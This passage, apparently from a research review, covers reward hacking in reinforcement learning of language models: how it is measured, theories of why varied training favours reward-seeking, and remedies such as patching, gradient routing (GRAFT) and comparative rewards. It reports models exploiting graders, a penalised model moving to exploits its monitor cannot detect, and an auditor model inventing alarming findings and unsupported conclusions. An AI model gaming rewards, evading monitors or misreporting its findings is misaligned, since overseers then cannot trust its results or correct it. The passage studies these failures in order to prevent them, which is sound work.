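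The researchers checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit rewards. On one style of code, that model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The measure therefore seems to track something real, although the o3 result comes from a single training run.

The result also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so one failed replication isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

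One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate in the model even if it is very rare at first. The likely reason is that a trick specific to one environment is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment.

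Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more formal account that breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them. The researchers tested this framework on real training runs. The paper also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, a greater variety of environments favors strategies that work across them, such as seeking reward. The largest training runs contain the most environments to patch and, if that prediction is right, also do the most to encourage a general search for exploits.

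### Patch each exploit or change the training

Wang and colleagues argue for structural remedies because they regard reward hacking as a consequence of compression. A reward reduces many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A patch can give one such pair different scores, but many other pairs still share one, and stronger optimization finds more of them. Wang and colleagues add that when designers update the policy and the evaluator in turn, the two may adapt to each other and preserve their shared blind spots.

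The proposed remedies fall into three groups: richer rewards, limits on optimization, and training in which the evaluator develops along with the policy. The explanation is plausible, but almost any exploit would fit it, so a list of exploits is weak evidence for it. The explanation also doesn't show that the remaining exploits are common or harmful enough to matter in a particular project.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete method, GRAFT, which leaves the reward alone and controls which part of the model learns the exploit. GRAFT adds two small sets of new neurons to the model and removes one of them after training. When a monitor flags an answer as an exploit, only the set that will be removed learns from it. Both sets learn from all other answers.

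The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model answers in code. The puzzles allowed three kinds of exploit, and the monitor could detect only one. Penalizing what a monitor flags can push a model toward exploits the monitor misses, and in this test such exploits made up about 26 percent of the penalized model's answers. With GRAFT, the rate of all exploits fell to nearly zero once the researchers removed the discardable neurons. On a version of the task that allowed no exploits, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added and removed the neurons without using the monitor, about 22 percent of answers still contained exploits.

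Ward and colleagues suggest that the model gained nothing by switching exploits during GRAFT training, because it could still earn full reward from the one the monitor detected. A penalty takes that reward away, which gives the next exploit an advantage it didn't have before. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller experiments where the model kept using undetected exploits throughout training.

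GRAFT also has drawbacks. Useful skills may end up in the neurons that the researchers remove, and if the model produces nothing but exploits, it has no honest answers to learn from. To protect performance, the researchers also trained the model without the discardable neurons on separate programming problems that allowed no exploits. Such problems may be hard to find. In six simpler environments, GRAFT reduced exploits more than any other method, but models trained with it often performed worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. Without the additional training, performance fell to near zero in two of the six.

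The evidence for GRAFT is still early. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

Changing the form of the reward is a less drastic option. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The second was a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behavior, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one.

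The comparisons were harder to exploit. The auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an audit quality of 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. But the new reward still needed a specific patch. The researchers had to mix in models with nothing to find, to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms.

The case for patching one exploit at a time is mainly practical. A patch may take only a few lines of code, and it doesn't need a new training method or a second set of neurons. Sims's settling period and Whidden's novelty threshold each ended an exploit in one round. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from the idea that correcting a few steps may be enough, and its results support this in four environments. A designer with one simulator and one task may never encounter the long series of exploits that SocioHack produced.

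This case is weaker for a language model that trains on hundreds of thousands of varied tasks, because there are many more exploits and few designers can compare the policy's behavior with the true reward after every patch. But the designer can still combine approaches. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors to set penalties and others to control which neurons learn. They recommend weighing the risk of undetected exploits against the better learning that penalties often allow. They deliberately chose environments where penalties fail and didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, so their experiments don't show how large that risk is.
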